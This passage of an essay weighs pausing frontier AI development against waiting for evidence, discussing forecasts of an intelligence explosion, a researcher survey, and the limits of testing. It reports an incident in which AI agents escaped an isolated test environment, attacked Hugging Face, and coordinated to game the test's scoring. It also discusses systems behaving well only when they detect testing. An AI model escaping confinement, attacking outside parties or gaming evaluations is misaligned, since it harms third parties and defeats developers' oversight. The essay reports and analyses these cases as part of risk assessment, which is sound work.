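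Longer pauses would allow more time but also delay more evidence. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing chips that can train advanced models with chips that can only run existing ones. This would stop the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two of the researchers, explains that people could keep using existing models. Researchers could therefore keep collecting evidence about how those models behave, but would learn little about more capable ones. The US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

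There is no agreed estimate of the losses from a pause. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September 2026, participants discussed how an eighteen-month pause might delay cancer cures. One of them, Nathan Lambert, argued that nobody can measure the frontier that companies propose to pace. If he is right, a rule that depends on measuring it could trigger too late or for no reason. Even so, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

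### Evidence that can arrive before the harm

Waiting is reasonable only for evidence that would come in time. Evidence about the speed of AI progress usually does, and it can lower an estimate as well as raise it. One route to catastrophe is an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's idea that AI systems could improve themselves faster and faster. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for the process to sustain itself. Later that autumn, he used data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the tasks AI completes in real research are much shorter than influential forecasts implied, and that the gap is growing.

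Other data point the other way. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal records and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* notes that the underlying data aren't public, so outsiders have to guess how much of this to believe. Narayanan, commenting on another set of Anthropic figures, argued that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from an intelligence explosion, because people still do the work that connects the tasks. He thinks regulators would do better to watch for a closed loop of self-improvement, where human oversight could break down, than to limit computing power.

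All of this is evidence about how soon very capable systems might exist. It is weaker evidence about whether people could control them, because a person can learn that progress is fast without learning anything about whether it is safe.

Failures of control can also provide early evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania's account, which is based on an investigation by METR and another research group, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to game it. The incident showed, before any catastrophe, that agents can coordinate on something their developers didn't intend. How much it should raise an estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on how much more likely such an incident is if a catastrophe is coming than if one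 isn't. The incident is a warning, but it isn't decisive, because a developer that eventually learns to control its systems might well have similar incidents along the way.

Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence up to December 2025, judged that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. If so, no such catastrophe would have happened yet whether or not more capable systems are dangerous, so its absence should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk from those systems.

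Some evidence comes only from taking the risk. Developers can test whether their safeguards hold against a system too weak to defeat them, and whether a stronger system behaves well when it may be able to tell that it is being tested. But until a system can take control, they can't fully check how it would behave if it could. If it then behaves well, they get good evidence, but only by taking the gamble that the evidence was supposed to inform. If it behaves badly, the evidence may come too late to use. Waiting can't provide this evidence in advance, so for that part of the question *f* is close to 0, and the choice has to rest on the estimate people already have.

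Moving in small steps reduces the problem, because each system is only a little more capable than one people have already observed, and a small failure may come before a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in resilience depends on something like this, and the Hugging Face attack gives it some support. But people know only about the failures that somebody noticed, so they can't tell from those failures how often a dangerous system would give no sign.
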